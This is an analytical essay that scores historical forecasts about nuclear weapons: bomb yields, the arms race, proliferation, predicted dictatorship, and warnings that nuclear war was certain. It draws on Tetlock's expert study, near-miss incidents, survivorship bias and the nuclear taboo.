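The error about the size of the first bombs came from engineering. Franck's committee assumed that a bomb would contain 20 kilograms of active material and that 6 percent of it, or 1.2 kilograms, would split. Splitting one kilogram releases about as much energy as 17,500 tons of TNT, so the bomb would equal about 21,000 tons. The calculation was correct, but the Nagasaki bomb released about the same energy from about six kilograms of plutonium, because a much larger share of it split.

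The forecast of more destructive bombs rested partly on inside knowledge. The journalist William Laurence recalled in *The Hell Bomb* that scientists at Los Alamos were considering designs for a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1945. In *One World or None*, as Time reported, Oppenheimer mentioned a type of bomb "investigated in a preliminary way" that would be too powerful for all but "very major targets such as greater New York". He was right that such powerful bombs were possible, but the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands in the million-ton range and aimed them at airfields and missile silos as well as large cities.

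The hydrogen bomb soon overtook the Franck committee's advice on scattering the cities. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy released:

$$A_2 = A_1\left(\frac{Y_2}{Y_1}\right)^{2/3}$$

The committee expected a 20,000-ton bomb to destroy about three square miles. It thought a sneak attack on 500 square miles would take about ten tons of atomic explosive, so it wanted to spread out the country's people and industry until no area of that size was worth attacking. Nine years later, in 1954, the United States tested a bomb 750 times as powerful as the 20,000-ton one. By the same rule, that bomb would have destroyed about 250 square miles, so two of them could have destroyed 500.

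In 1953 Oppenheimer claimed that the insiders had expected all this. *Candor about the effects of our Atomic Weapons*, another of johnw's essays, quotes him as saying they had good reason to expect first ten bombs, then a hundred, and eventually perhaps a hundred thousand, with yields rising to perhaps a hundred million tons. The upper figures are close to the peak of 70,300 warheads and to the Soviet bomb of 1961, which its designers had planned for a hundred million tons before halving its power. But he wrote this after the first American hydrogen explosion, and a forecast recalled eight years later deserves less credit than one published at the time.

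The scientists gave no date for long-range missiles, though Urey and Ridenour both expected them to carry atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told senators in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile less than twelve years later, in August 1957, so the scientists who took rockets seriously had the better forecast.

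Extending the trend of the first fifteen years would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next sixty, because neither the number of warheads nor their yields kept rising. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Average yields also fell because, as a Hoover Institution essay explains, accurate missiles don't need such large warheads.

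The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising again in the coming years, according to its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

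### Whether the race began the morning after

The Franck committee forecast that, unless nations reached an effective agreement, an arms race would start by "the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. They reached no such agreement, and the race started about two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin ordered that the bomb be the Soviet state's highest priority.

The forecast was fairly safe. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked on a bomb during the war, and the Americans had built theirs because they thought they were already in a race. But the committee deserves some credit for making the forecast in June, since Groves still doubted it when he testified to senators in November, three months after Stalin's order.

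The committee also argued that keeping the bomb hidden would delay the race and give the Americans time to reach mass production, which was five or six years away. It addressed this argument to people who had no hope of an agreement, and the aim was to lengthen the American lead. Keeping the bomb hidden also ruled out the committee's better-known proposal, a demonstration in the desert or on a barren island, because that would have shown everyone that the bomb worked.

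Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project first priority only after Hiroshima, which suggests that keeping the bomb secret would have slowed it. But the bombing may not have been the only reason, because the war with Japan was ending in the same weeks, which freed people and money for new projects.

In any case, the silence could not have lasted five years. Hundreds of thousands of people had worked on the project, Congress would have wanted to know where $2 billion had gone, and the committee itself expected scientists to move to universities and continue related research. Restraint probably couldn't have prevented the arms race, but it might have delayed the Soviet program by a year or so and perhaps improved the chances of an agreement, though nobody can estimate by how much.

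Once the race was under way, forecasters did much worse at predicting its pace. Yusuf reports that an American intelligence estimate of 1957 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were only four. In the late 1960s some analysts expected 7,000 Soviet launchers for antimissile defense, but the Soviet Union built about 100. Estimates of medium-range missiles, however, were too low throughout the Cold War. Yusuf concludes that the overestimates gave American officials a reason to build a much larger arsenal than deterrence required.

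### How many countries would have the bomb

In June 1946 Urey went on Chicago radio with Thomas Finletter, a lawyer, and Edward Shils, a sociologist, to discuss the spread of atomic energy. The transcript is *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946). Urey expected "a great many" atomic plants around the world in five or ten years, "or maybe somewhat longer", for peace or for war. Reaching that number took about twenty years, and most of the plants produced electricity. He was vaguer about weapons and said only that other nations would get the bomb "in time". He also predicted that countries already making bombs would come to have an interest in continuing. He was largely right, since South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up.

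Three of the six countries that Seitz and Bethe considered in 1946 eventually built a bomb. Warnings that there would be dozens of nuclear states came later, mostly from people outside the scientists' movement. The table scores six lists that Yusuf describes. A country counts as armed if it has tested a nuclear device or if historians generally believe it built one, as with Israel and South Africa.

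| Forecast | Countries named | Armed by the deadline | Ever armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, 1957 | 3, within ten years | 1 | 1 |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12, within five years | 2 | 3 |
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, 1963 | 8, within ten years | 2 | 4 |
| Leonard Beaton, defense writer, 1966 | 24, by 1995 | 2 | 2 |
| Intelligence estimate, 1966 | 4, no common date | No deadline | 3 |
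| CIA, 1975 | 10, no common date | No deadline | 2 |

President Kennedy made the most famous forecast in March 1963, when he warned of 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. At the end of that decade there were seven or eight nuclear states in all. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States and Russia own about 86 percent of the warheads. None of the six lists in the table includes North Korea.

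Most of these forecasters described what countries could do, but readers took them to be predicting what countries would do. The National Planning Association's study, which Hohenemser wrote with two colleagues, ranked countries by their technology and industry. The list may have been right about ability, since Belgium, Canada and Switzerland probably could have built a bomb. But Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, drew the stronger conclusion in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it had the means. Beaton and his colleague John Maddox reckoned that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to.

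Yusuf traces the pessimism of the 1950s and early 1960s partly to this habit of treating technology as the driving force and neglecting intent. Many of the countries on the lists were American allies that preferred American protection to a bomb of their own. In 1960 the government's own analysts predicted that the allies would hold back as long as American guarantees remained credible. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, puts more blame on a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future that American experts and policymakers shared. This shared view would explain why so many lists were wrong in the same direction.

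Forecasters could also be too optimistic, as they were about China. In 1957 American intelligence placed China among the countries least likely to build a bomb soon, and in 1962 it predicted that a Chinese test might be delayed by several years beyond 1963. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, using enriched uranium when every estimate had expected plutonium. A later forecast erred in the other direction. In 1977 the American scholar Michael Mandelbaum thought that China might match the superpowers' forces by 2000 if its relations with them kept getting worse. China now has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

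Some of the forecasts may have failed because people acted on them. Beaton allowed that arms-control agreements could change the course he described, and two years later governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. Sweden had a serious weapons program and dropped it, and it would be unfair to count the warnings about Sweden as simple mistakes. But Beaton also listed Austria, Belgium, Greece and Mexico, which had no weapons programs to give up, so the treaty can't explain all of his error.

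### Specialists' forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether specialists could do better. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

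Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them counted as proliferation experts because of their careers or publications, and the others were highly educated generalists. India and Pakistan changed status in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The team had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so five of the 42 long-range questions (12 percent) involved a country that changed status.

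| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always stating the true rate of change | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The third line is a demanding standard because it uses the true rate, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The experts beat it easily at the two longer horizons. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the others gave 52 and 13 percent. When the experts put the chance of a change above one half, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Both groups expected somewhat more spread over 25 years than occurred.

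The 1997 answers also cast doubt on Yusuf's claim that virtually no one expected India to declare itself a nuclear power in 1998. Tetlock's team didn't ask about India in 1997, but one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring". The eleven experts gave Pakistan an average 58 percent chance of doing so within five years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, participants spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose a subject on which forecasters had a good chance of doing well. The scale used steps of ten percentage points, so participants had to round small risks to zero or 10 percent. The analysis may also overstate the strength of the result, since it treats forecasts for the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, and only three countries ever changed status. On a parallel set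 of questions about borders and secession, specialists did no better than generalists. The study shows that some people can forecast which countries will get the bomb, but not how often such skill would appear in other subjects.

### Lost liberties

According to *Time*'s summary, Urey's chapter in *One World or None* predicted that Americans would lose their liberties to "a rigid military dictatorship" long before any bombs fell. Generals would make decisions in secret, secret police would hunt for spies and saboteurs, and the same would happen in every country.

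Urey explained his reasoning on the radio that June. He said an atomic war could start without warning and end quickly, so a threatened country would have to stay on the alert day and night, year after year. It would have to decide whether to scatter its cities, and someone would have to tell people where to live. Urey replied "I cannot imagine anything else" when Finletter asked if he meant a fully authoritarian state run by a few people at the top.

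He was right about secrecy. The 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Eighty years later, most nuclear states publish almost nothing about the size of their arsenals, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Britain stopped giving figures for its operational forces in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.

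He was also partly right about fear and the hunt for spies. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. Historians estimate that over the next nine years the government screened about five million people and dismissed some 2,700, and that about 12,000 resigned. States, universities and companies ran their own purges. The bomb made the search for spies more urgent, especially after the arrest of Fuchs, but it wasn't the only cause. The United States had gone through a similar panic about Communists in 1919 and 1920, before atomic bombs existed.

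In one respect, a few people did gain the power Urey feared. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress or the courts, and voters have no say in the decision when it is made.

But there was no dictatorship. The opposition party won the presidency in 1952, and power has changed hands many times since. In June 1952, in the middle of the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Britain, France, India and Israel also built bombs and kept holding elections. If we read Urey's words as a probability of 95 percent, his forecast of dictatorship has a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible.

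In a 2007 retrospective for the Federation of American Scientists, Oelrich called Urey "right on target" about fear and secrecy. That judgment is fair, but it leaves out Urey's prediction of dictatorship, the boldest part of the forecast.

Urey wrongly assumed that governments would do whatever safety seemed to require. If they had tried to move tens of millions of people out of the cities, they might well have needed the powers he described. American governments decided against it and relied on the threat of retaliation instead. The constant alert did come, but mainly for military crews, and most civilians could ignore it. About 2,100 warheads around the world are still ready for use at short notice.

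The fourth of the six statements, that preparedness would ruin the social order, is harder to judge. If preparedness means large forces, constant alert and secrecy, the United States tried it and the social order survived. If it means rebuilding the country to withstand an atomic attack, the United States never did so, and the forecast was not tested there. Switzerland came closer, requiring shelters in new buildings from the 1960s. It eventually had shelter places for its whole population, and it is still a democracy.

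### Why governments were harder to predict than weapons

The scientists knew what limited a bomb's power, and they knew about designs that the public had never heard of. They knew much less about how a Swedish cabinet or an American president would act under threat. Urey, a chemist, had to guess, and he wrongly expected danger to leave governments no choice. Healey made much the same mistake about countries able to build a bomb.

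Technical forecasts were also easier to get right, because a forecast that a country can build a bomb may be correct even if the country never tries. A forecast that it will build one is correct only if the country is able to, decides to and has enough time. Forecasters who assume that any country able to build a bomb will decide to do so usually overestimate the bomb's spread. The Soviet bomb was an exception in Gordin's account, because forecasters underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to get it.

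The rule has limits, since the Franck committee was wrong about scarcity and American analysts were wrong about China's uranium. The size of an arsenal also depends partly on political choices, which is why extrapolating stockpiles worked during the Cold War and failed when it ended.

The proliferation experts showed that it was possible to forecast political choices. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few simple questions, none of them about how good a country's physicists are, might reproduce most of the experts' judgments: whether the country has an active weapons program, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could persuade it to stop.

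## Warnings that nuclear war was nearly certain

Between 1945 and 1961, atomic scientists and their allies called nuclear war "inevitable", "almost a certainty" and, in one famous speech, certain within ten years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many of the scientists sounded surer about war than about anything else, although forecasting it required them to predict political choices, which they had mostly done badly.

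### Einstein, Urey and Szilard

Einstein made the plainest forecast. He said in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that "war is inevitable" as long as there are sovereign nations with great power. He added that he wasn't predicting when war would come, and that it had been inevitable before the bomb existed too.

Urey tied his forecast of inevitable war to the first Soviet bomb. Time reported that at the same meeting in 1947 he also predicted that the United Nations talks on atomic control would make no progress. That forecast, also political, was right.

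Szilard published *To Stalin* as an open letter in the *Bulletin* in late 1947, after he asked the Attorney General for permission to send it privately and didn't get it. He wanted Stalin to speak to the American people by radio, perhaps once a month, and offer them a general settlement. He thought that if Soviet-American relations kept getting worse for six months, the two governments would "more likely than not" lose control of events. After that, it might take only "a few short years" before some general in the Balkans or admiral in the Mediterranean caused an incident that led to war.

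Szilard's forecast is unusually specific, with a condition, a time horizon and a probability above one half. Relations did get worse, as Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. The six-month part of the forecast cannot be scored directly, because nobody can observe the moment when governments lose control. The war that Szilard expected to follow never came, although there were more than enough incidents in Berlin and Korea that could have started it.

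Beside the letter, the *Bulletin* printed excerpts from a memorandum that Szilard had written in March 1945 for President Roosevelt, who died before it reached him. Szilard argued that in an arms race, fear that the other side might strike first could drive a country to start a war, even if both sides had goodwill. If the great powers set up controls and kept them working for a few years, Americans would "perhaps have a chance" of getting through the century with their cities intact. He evidently thought the chance would be poor without controls. The powers never set up such controls, but the cities survived the century.

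An accompanying editorial signed "E.R.", presumably by Rabinowitch, said that only the "miracle" of a comprehensive settlement could prevent a war between the two powers, and cited Fermi's definition of a miracle as an event with a 10 percent chance. This implies a probability of war of about 90 percent, with no deadline. Over the next forty years the two countries neither reached such a settlement nor went to war, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 for any deadline in that period.

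In May 1955 the American diplomat Bowles wrote to Szilard about Szilard's latest appeal in *The New York Times* to end the cold war before it became open war (Bowles, 1955).

### Russell and Snow

Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, reprinted a speech he had given to the House of Lords in November 1945. In it, he said it was not "unduly optimistic" to expect no great war within ten years. He was right, unless the Korean War counts as a great war. But he also warned that unless nations abolished great wars altogether, rather than just making them rare, one would eventually ruin civilization.

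Russell's forecasts became darker. In *The Future of Mankind*, a 1950 essay, he predicted that unless something "unforeseeable" happened, by the end of the century the human race would be extinct, reduced to barbarism, or united under a single government. None of the three has happened, as UnHerd (2021) points out, though Russell's exception was broad enough to cover almost any outcome.

Russell called nuclear war a statistical near-certainty in 1957, according to *From protest to survival* (Thompson, 1986), a lecture by a historian who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Russell explained his reasoning in a 1961 book. He wrote that American bombers started toward Russia whenever radar seemed to show an attack, and that operators had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles. He considered an accidental war "not very probable" in any given month but "almost a certainty"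 over the months and years of the cold war. As long as the policy of instant retaliation lasted, he wrote, people survived each year "only by luck".

Snow's forecast is the best known, partly because the economist Thomas Schelling recalled it in his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). Schelling described a front-page story in *The New York Times* from 1960 in which Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. Schelling remembered that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

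Snow's forecast was conditional, which affects how it should be scored. He gave it in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960, which *Science* printed the next month as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said governments could accept some restriction of nuclear arms, beginning with an end to tests, and run the risks that went with it. Otherwise the arms race would speed up, and within six years China and several other states would have a stock of bombs. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said. He called this a certainty in the statistical sense, because with enough weapons in enough countries, accident, folly or madness would set some of them off.

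Snow had been thinking along these lines for some time. In *Honorary Degree Assembly*, an address at Dartmouth College, Snow (1960) discussed acts that are innocent one at a time but together make harm a statistical certainty. An article he wrote for The Spectator in 1954 was more hopeful.

A single accidental explosion would have fulfilled the forecast in *Science*, while the version Schelling remembered required a war. Neither came true, because no nuclear weapon exploded outside a test between the forecast and the end of 1970. The closest events were the crashes of American bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, when the conventional explosives in some of their hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

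Similar warnings returned with the tensions of the early 1980s. Humphry (1982) quotes the diplomat George Kennan comparing the nuclear powers to "lemmings heading for the sea". Thompson noted that the nuclear war Russell had called nearly certain had not happened in thirty years, but made much the same forecast for the next thirty.

| Forecast | Horizon | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1945: war "is inevitable" | None | While powerful sovereign nations exist | Condition met, no nuclear war |
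| Russell, 1945: no great war | Ten years | None | Right, if Korea doesn't count |
| Urey, 1947: war inevitable | None | Once the Soviet Union can make bombs | Condition met in 1949, no nuclear war |
| Szilard, 1947: governments lose control, "more likely than not" | Six months, then war in perhaps "a few short years" | If relations keep getting worse | Condition met, no war between them |
| E.R., 1947: only a "miracle" prevents war | None | Without a general settlement | Condition met for forty years, no war |
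| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | Unless something "unforeseeable" happens | None of the three |
| Snow, 1960: some bombs go off | Ten years | No agreement on tests, a faster arms race | Condition mostly met, no explosion |
| Russell, 1961: war "almost a certainty" | "Months and years" | While instant retaliation lasts | Condition largely met, no war |
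| Thompson, 1986: nuclear war very likely | Thirty years | Without a "dramatic resolution" | The Cold War ended, so perhaps void |

### People who gave lower odds, or none

The historian Arnold Toynbee made a much better forecast in 1949. According to a news story reprinted by Paleo-Future (2008), a blog about old predictions, he expected the cold war to last fifty years, mainly in Asia, and said that a "shooting war is not inevitable" in that time. He would be "extremely surprised" if either side started one. He was right that the main powers would not go to war with each other, though fighting began in Korea the next year. Toynbee started from what the two sides wanted and concluded that a cold war served both better than a real one.

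Some people who studied the bomb agreed with him about motives. Brodie and his Yale colleagues argued in 1946 that fear of retaliation could prevent an atomic war. Ten years later Warren Amster and Chalmers Sherwin went further in the *Bulletin*. They thought peace between two powers might be practically permanent if neither could defend its own cities or destroy the other's retaliatory forces.

Several of the most eminent atomic scientists did not estimate the chance of war. Bohr argued for an open world in a public letter to the United Nations in 1950. In 1953 Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other "only at the risk of his own life". Readers could take this comparison as a reason either to expect war or to doubt it would happen.

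### A small risk repeated for ever

Russell, Snow and Rabinowitch's colleagues in the disarmament debate relied on the same basic argument. Its fullest statement is in *Disarmament* (1957), a paper for the first Pugwash conference, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Canada. *Disarmament* adds up the chance of war at every moment between the present and permanent peace. It concludes that if mutual deterrence has to last indefinitely, the chance that it will eventually end in war approaches one.

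If the annual probability of nuclear war is always $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For any $p$ above zero, the chance of avoiding war shrinks toward zero as the years go by. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster's grandchildren will live to see the war, because that depends on the size of $p$. At 10 percent a year, there is an even chance of war within seven years. At 1 percent it takes 69 years to reach an even chance, and at 0.1 percent almost 700.

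The paper uses an analogy from chemistry to argue that deterrence raises the "activation barrier" a country would have to cross to start a war, but leaves the world in a "metastable" state, which looks stable but isn't. Metastable materials can last a very long time, however. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressures, yet some diamonds are billions of years old.

The annual probability can also change. If it is $p_1$ in the first year, $p_2$ in the next, and so on, the chance of peace is

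$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

War is still certain eventually if the yearly probability of war never falls below some fixed level above zero, but it may never come if that probability falls fast enough. For example, if the probability starts at 2 percent and drops by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance that there will never be a war is about 67 percent.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war falls too slowly, war is still nearly certain eventually. Suppose the risk is 1 in 50 in the first year, 1 in 51 in the next, 1 in 52 in the year after and so on. The chance of avoiding war is then about 39 percent over 77 years and 5 percent over a thousand, and it keeps falling toward zero. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the world becomes safer, which the people who made it in public rarely discussed.

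Lewis Richardson's data on 315 wars since the early nineteenth century provide one reason to think the risk stays roughly constant. According to The Strategist's *On the eve of destruction?*, he looked for trends or warning signs and found that wars break out essentially at random. The wars he studied ranged from small conflicts to world wars, and nearly all of them predated nuclear weapons. His finding makes a constant rate a reasonable starting point for wars in general, but it doesn't show whether the chance of a nuclear war was the same in 1962 as in 1995.

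The Pugwash paper was more careful than most of the public warnings. It conceded that over any short period, mutual deterrence was probably the safest arrangement, and that partial disarmament would probably make war more likely for a while. It argued that this extra danger was worth accepting only if disarmament brought permanent peace sooner.

Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 1 percent risk of war each year forever, while disarmament carries a 3 percent risk each year for twenty years and none after that. Disarmament then gives the world a 54 percent chance of avoiding war. Under deterrence, the chance of having avoided war stays above 54 percent for the first sixty years, then falls below it. The case for disarmament therefore depends on caring about the distant future and on being able to eliminate the risk. If a risk of 1 percent a year remained after the first twenty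 years, disarmament would always have the lower chance of avoiding war.

### What 77 years without nuclear war show

Two or more countries have had nuclear weapons for the 77 years from the first Soviet test to the end of 2026. The table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would be at four constant annual probabilities of war. The last column shows how likely each of the four would now seem to a person who thought them equally likely in 1949 and updated on the evidence.

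| Annual probability | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Belief in this rate now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 46 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 percent | 21 percent | 31 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.04 percent |

Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a steady risk of 10 percent a year and fairly strong evidence against 5 percent, but almost no evidence against 1 percent. The chance of such a record is 46 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent, and only twice that, 93 percent, if the risk is 0.1 percent. So we can't tell from the record whether the danger will probably cause a war within a lifetime or will probably take centuries to do so.

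Snow's claim was much stronger than any rate in the table. If we read "certainty" as a 95 percent chance of a bomb going off within ten years, the implied annual probability is about 26 percent. The ten quiet years that followed had a 5 percent chance at that rate, compared with 90 percent if the risk was 1 percent a year. The single decade Snow's forecast covered therefore favors the lower estimate by about 18 to 1. His Brier score is at least 0.90, and 1 if we read "certainty" as 100 percent.

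Russell's forecast is harder to judge, because "months and years" could mean a very long time. "Almost a certainty" was badly wrong if he meant the rest of the Cold War, which lasted about another thirty years, but he may yet be right if he meant centuries. Einstein's forecast is hard to judge for the same reason, though he at least told his readers that he was giving no date.

### Whether the conditions were met

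Defenders of the warnings can point out that most were conditional. Urey's condition was met in 1949, and Szilard's within months. It is less clear whether Snow's was met.

In Schelling's version, only drastic reductions could have prevented war, but the world's warheads rose from about 20,000 in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970. In Snow's own text, the road to disaster began with "no agreement on tests", a condition that seems to have been mostly met. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did agree in August 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, so a generous scorer could call the forecast void. But all three kept testing underground, the arms race continued, and France and China joined it. Snow had also described a test ban as a mere token, a beginning for real restrictions, which didn't come until 1972.

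He was right about China, which tested its first bomb less than four years after the speech, but the "several other states" were fewer than he expected. *Accidental War*, an early-1960s article by Goldstein and Miller, also reports his prediction that 12 countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965. Only five had tested a bomb by the end of that year. The article's estimate of the world's stockpile, 70,000 megatons and almost doubling every year, was far too high. The explosive power of the American arsenal peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960 and then fell, even as the number of warheads kept growing.

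Thompson's forecast has the strongest case for being treated as void, because the exception he allowed for arguably occurred. He expected nuclear war by about 2016 unless there was a dramatic resolution of the world's predicament, and five years after his lecture the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### Near misses

Russell's and Snow's defenders can also argue that the world was lucky. Someone who warns a gambler against Russian roulette isn't wrong just because the gambler survives. The best evidence for this is the near misses, incidents that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons.

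Russell's story about the moon was broadly true. In October 1960 the new American warning radar in Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. On 24 January 1961, three days before the date on Snow's article in *Science*, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government safety engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

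The most dangerous moments probably came during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of this account.

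In November 1979 an exercise program simulating a large Soviet attack ran on the live computers of the American warning center. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

These incidents confirm that the mechanism Russell described was real, but we can't tell from them how close it came to producing a war. In 2014 Chatham House, a British policy institute, published a study of 13 such cases between 1962 and 2002. Nobody knows how likely each case was to lead to nuclear use. If the chance was 1 percent in each, the combined chance was about 12 percent. If it was 10 percent in each, the combined chance was about 75 percent.

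Even the officials who handled the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how likely war had been. President Kennedy, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, put the odds at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought they might have been as low as one in a hundred.

Historians and political scientists have continued to argue about how much luck helped prevent nuclear war. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, credited its peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found that American safety systems had failed more often than officials admitted, sometimes because extra safeguards created new ways to fail. Pelopidas has argued that scholars underestimate luck because they find it hard to fit into an explanation. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 crises and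 technical incidents in 2017 and concluded instead that leaders were prudent, the safeguards worked as intended, and few of the famous close calls were really close.

Petrov's judgment was fortunate, because he could have reported an attack. A report would have raised the danger without making a launch certain, since there were other officers above him and ground radars would have shown nothing. Historians who treat every false alarm as a near launch will therefore overestimate the risk. But they will underestimate it if they treat every caught mistake as proof that the system worked, because some people caught mistakes by ignoring their instructions.

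Luck explains the failure of some warnings more plausibly than others. If the true risk of nuclear war was 3 percent a year, the world had about a 10 percent chance of going 77 years without one, which is lucky but not astonishing. Snow's warning could have been sound only if the world was far luckier than that in a single decade.

### Only survivors can keep score

Survivorship bias also affects the whole calculation. Anyone looking back has survived, whatever the risk was. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record that the warnings were right.

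How much this matters depends on how many people a war would have left. Let $q$ be the chance of no war in the period and $s$ the share of people who would have survived one. Some philosophers think we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the people who might have been around to ask. On that view, the chance of finding ourselves in a history without a war is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)s}$$

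At an annual risk of 5 percent, $q$ is about 2 percent. If a war had killed two-thirds of mankind, as Einstein suggested, the formula gives about 6 percent, so the peaceful record is still good evidence against a risk that high. If a war had left only one person in a hundred alive, the formula gives 66 percent, and the record would be almost worthless as evidence.

The formula is contested, and it hardly supports Snow's forecast even if it is right. An accidental nuclear explosion at one air base, or a few nuclear bombs in a local war, would have left almost everyone alive to notice, and neither has happened. Anyone who thinks the risk of total war was high, and that we underestimate it because only survivors can look back, has to explain why these much smaller events, which should have been more common, did not happen.

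### Protest, taboo and self-defeating warnings

The forecasts of nuclear war may have proved wrong because the warnings led people to prevent it. The scientists certainly hoped their forecasts would be self-defeating in this way. Thompson made this case in his lecture, arguing that whenever statesmen considered using nuclear weapons, they knew it would outrage opinion everywhere, so an alert public was the "true deterrent".

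Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, has found much evidence for this view in government records. In *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), he argues that popular protest pushed reluctant governments toward test bans and arms control and made them less willing to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions about using the bomb, from Japan to the Gulf War of 1991. She concluded that a growing belief that nuclear weapons were unacceptable, rather than fear of retaliation, kept American leaders from using them against opponents who couldn't hit back. She credits protesters and nonnuclear countries with helping to create that belief.

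Schelling's lecture gives a short history of that belief. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told colleagues that they had to "remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons. In 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In 1964 President Johnson declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He pointed to the 19 years in which no nation had used one, and seemed to treat that record as a reason for continued restraint.

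Dulles's complaints are especially good evidence because he wanted the taboo gone and so had no motive to exaggerate it. Schelling also notes that the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan, and that he never heard of anyone discussing nuclear weapons during it. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay nonnuclear, yet they spent heavily on conventional forces that would be useful only if it could. Schelling considers this a form of arms control that neither side admitted to.

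If Schelling is right, each year without nuclear use made the next use less likely, so the annual probability fell over time and the argument from repetition loses its main premise. But the taboo can't explain the first few years. There was no tradition of non-use in 1950, and Schelling didn't recall anyone then wanting to keep the bomb out of Korea for the sake of one. He also didn't know whether the taboo would have survived a breach. If Truman had used the bomb against Chinese troops, the horror might have strengthened the restraint, or people might have come to see nuclear weapons as merely useful.

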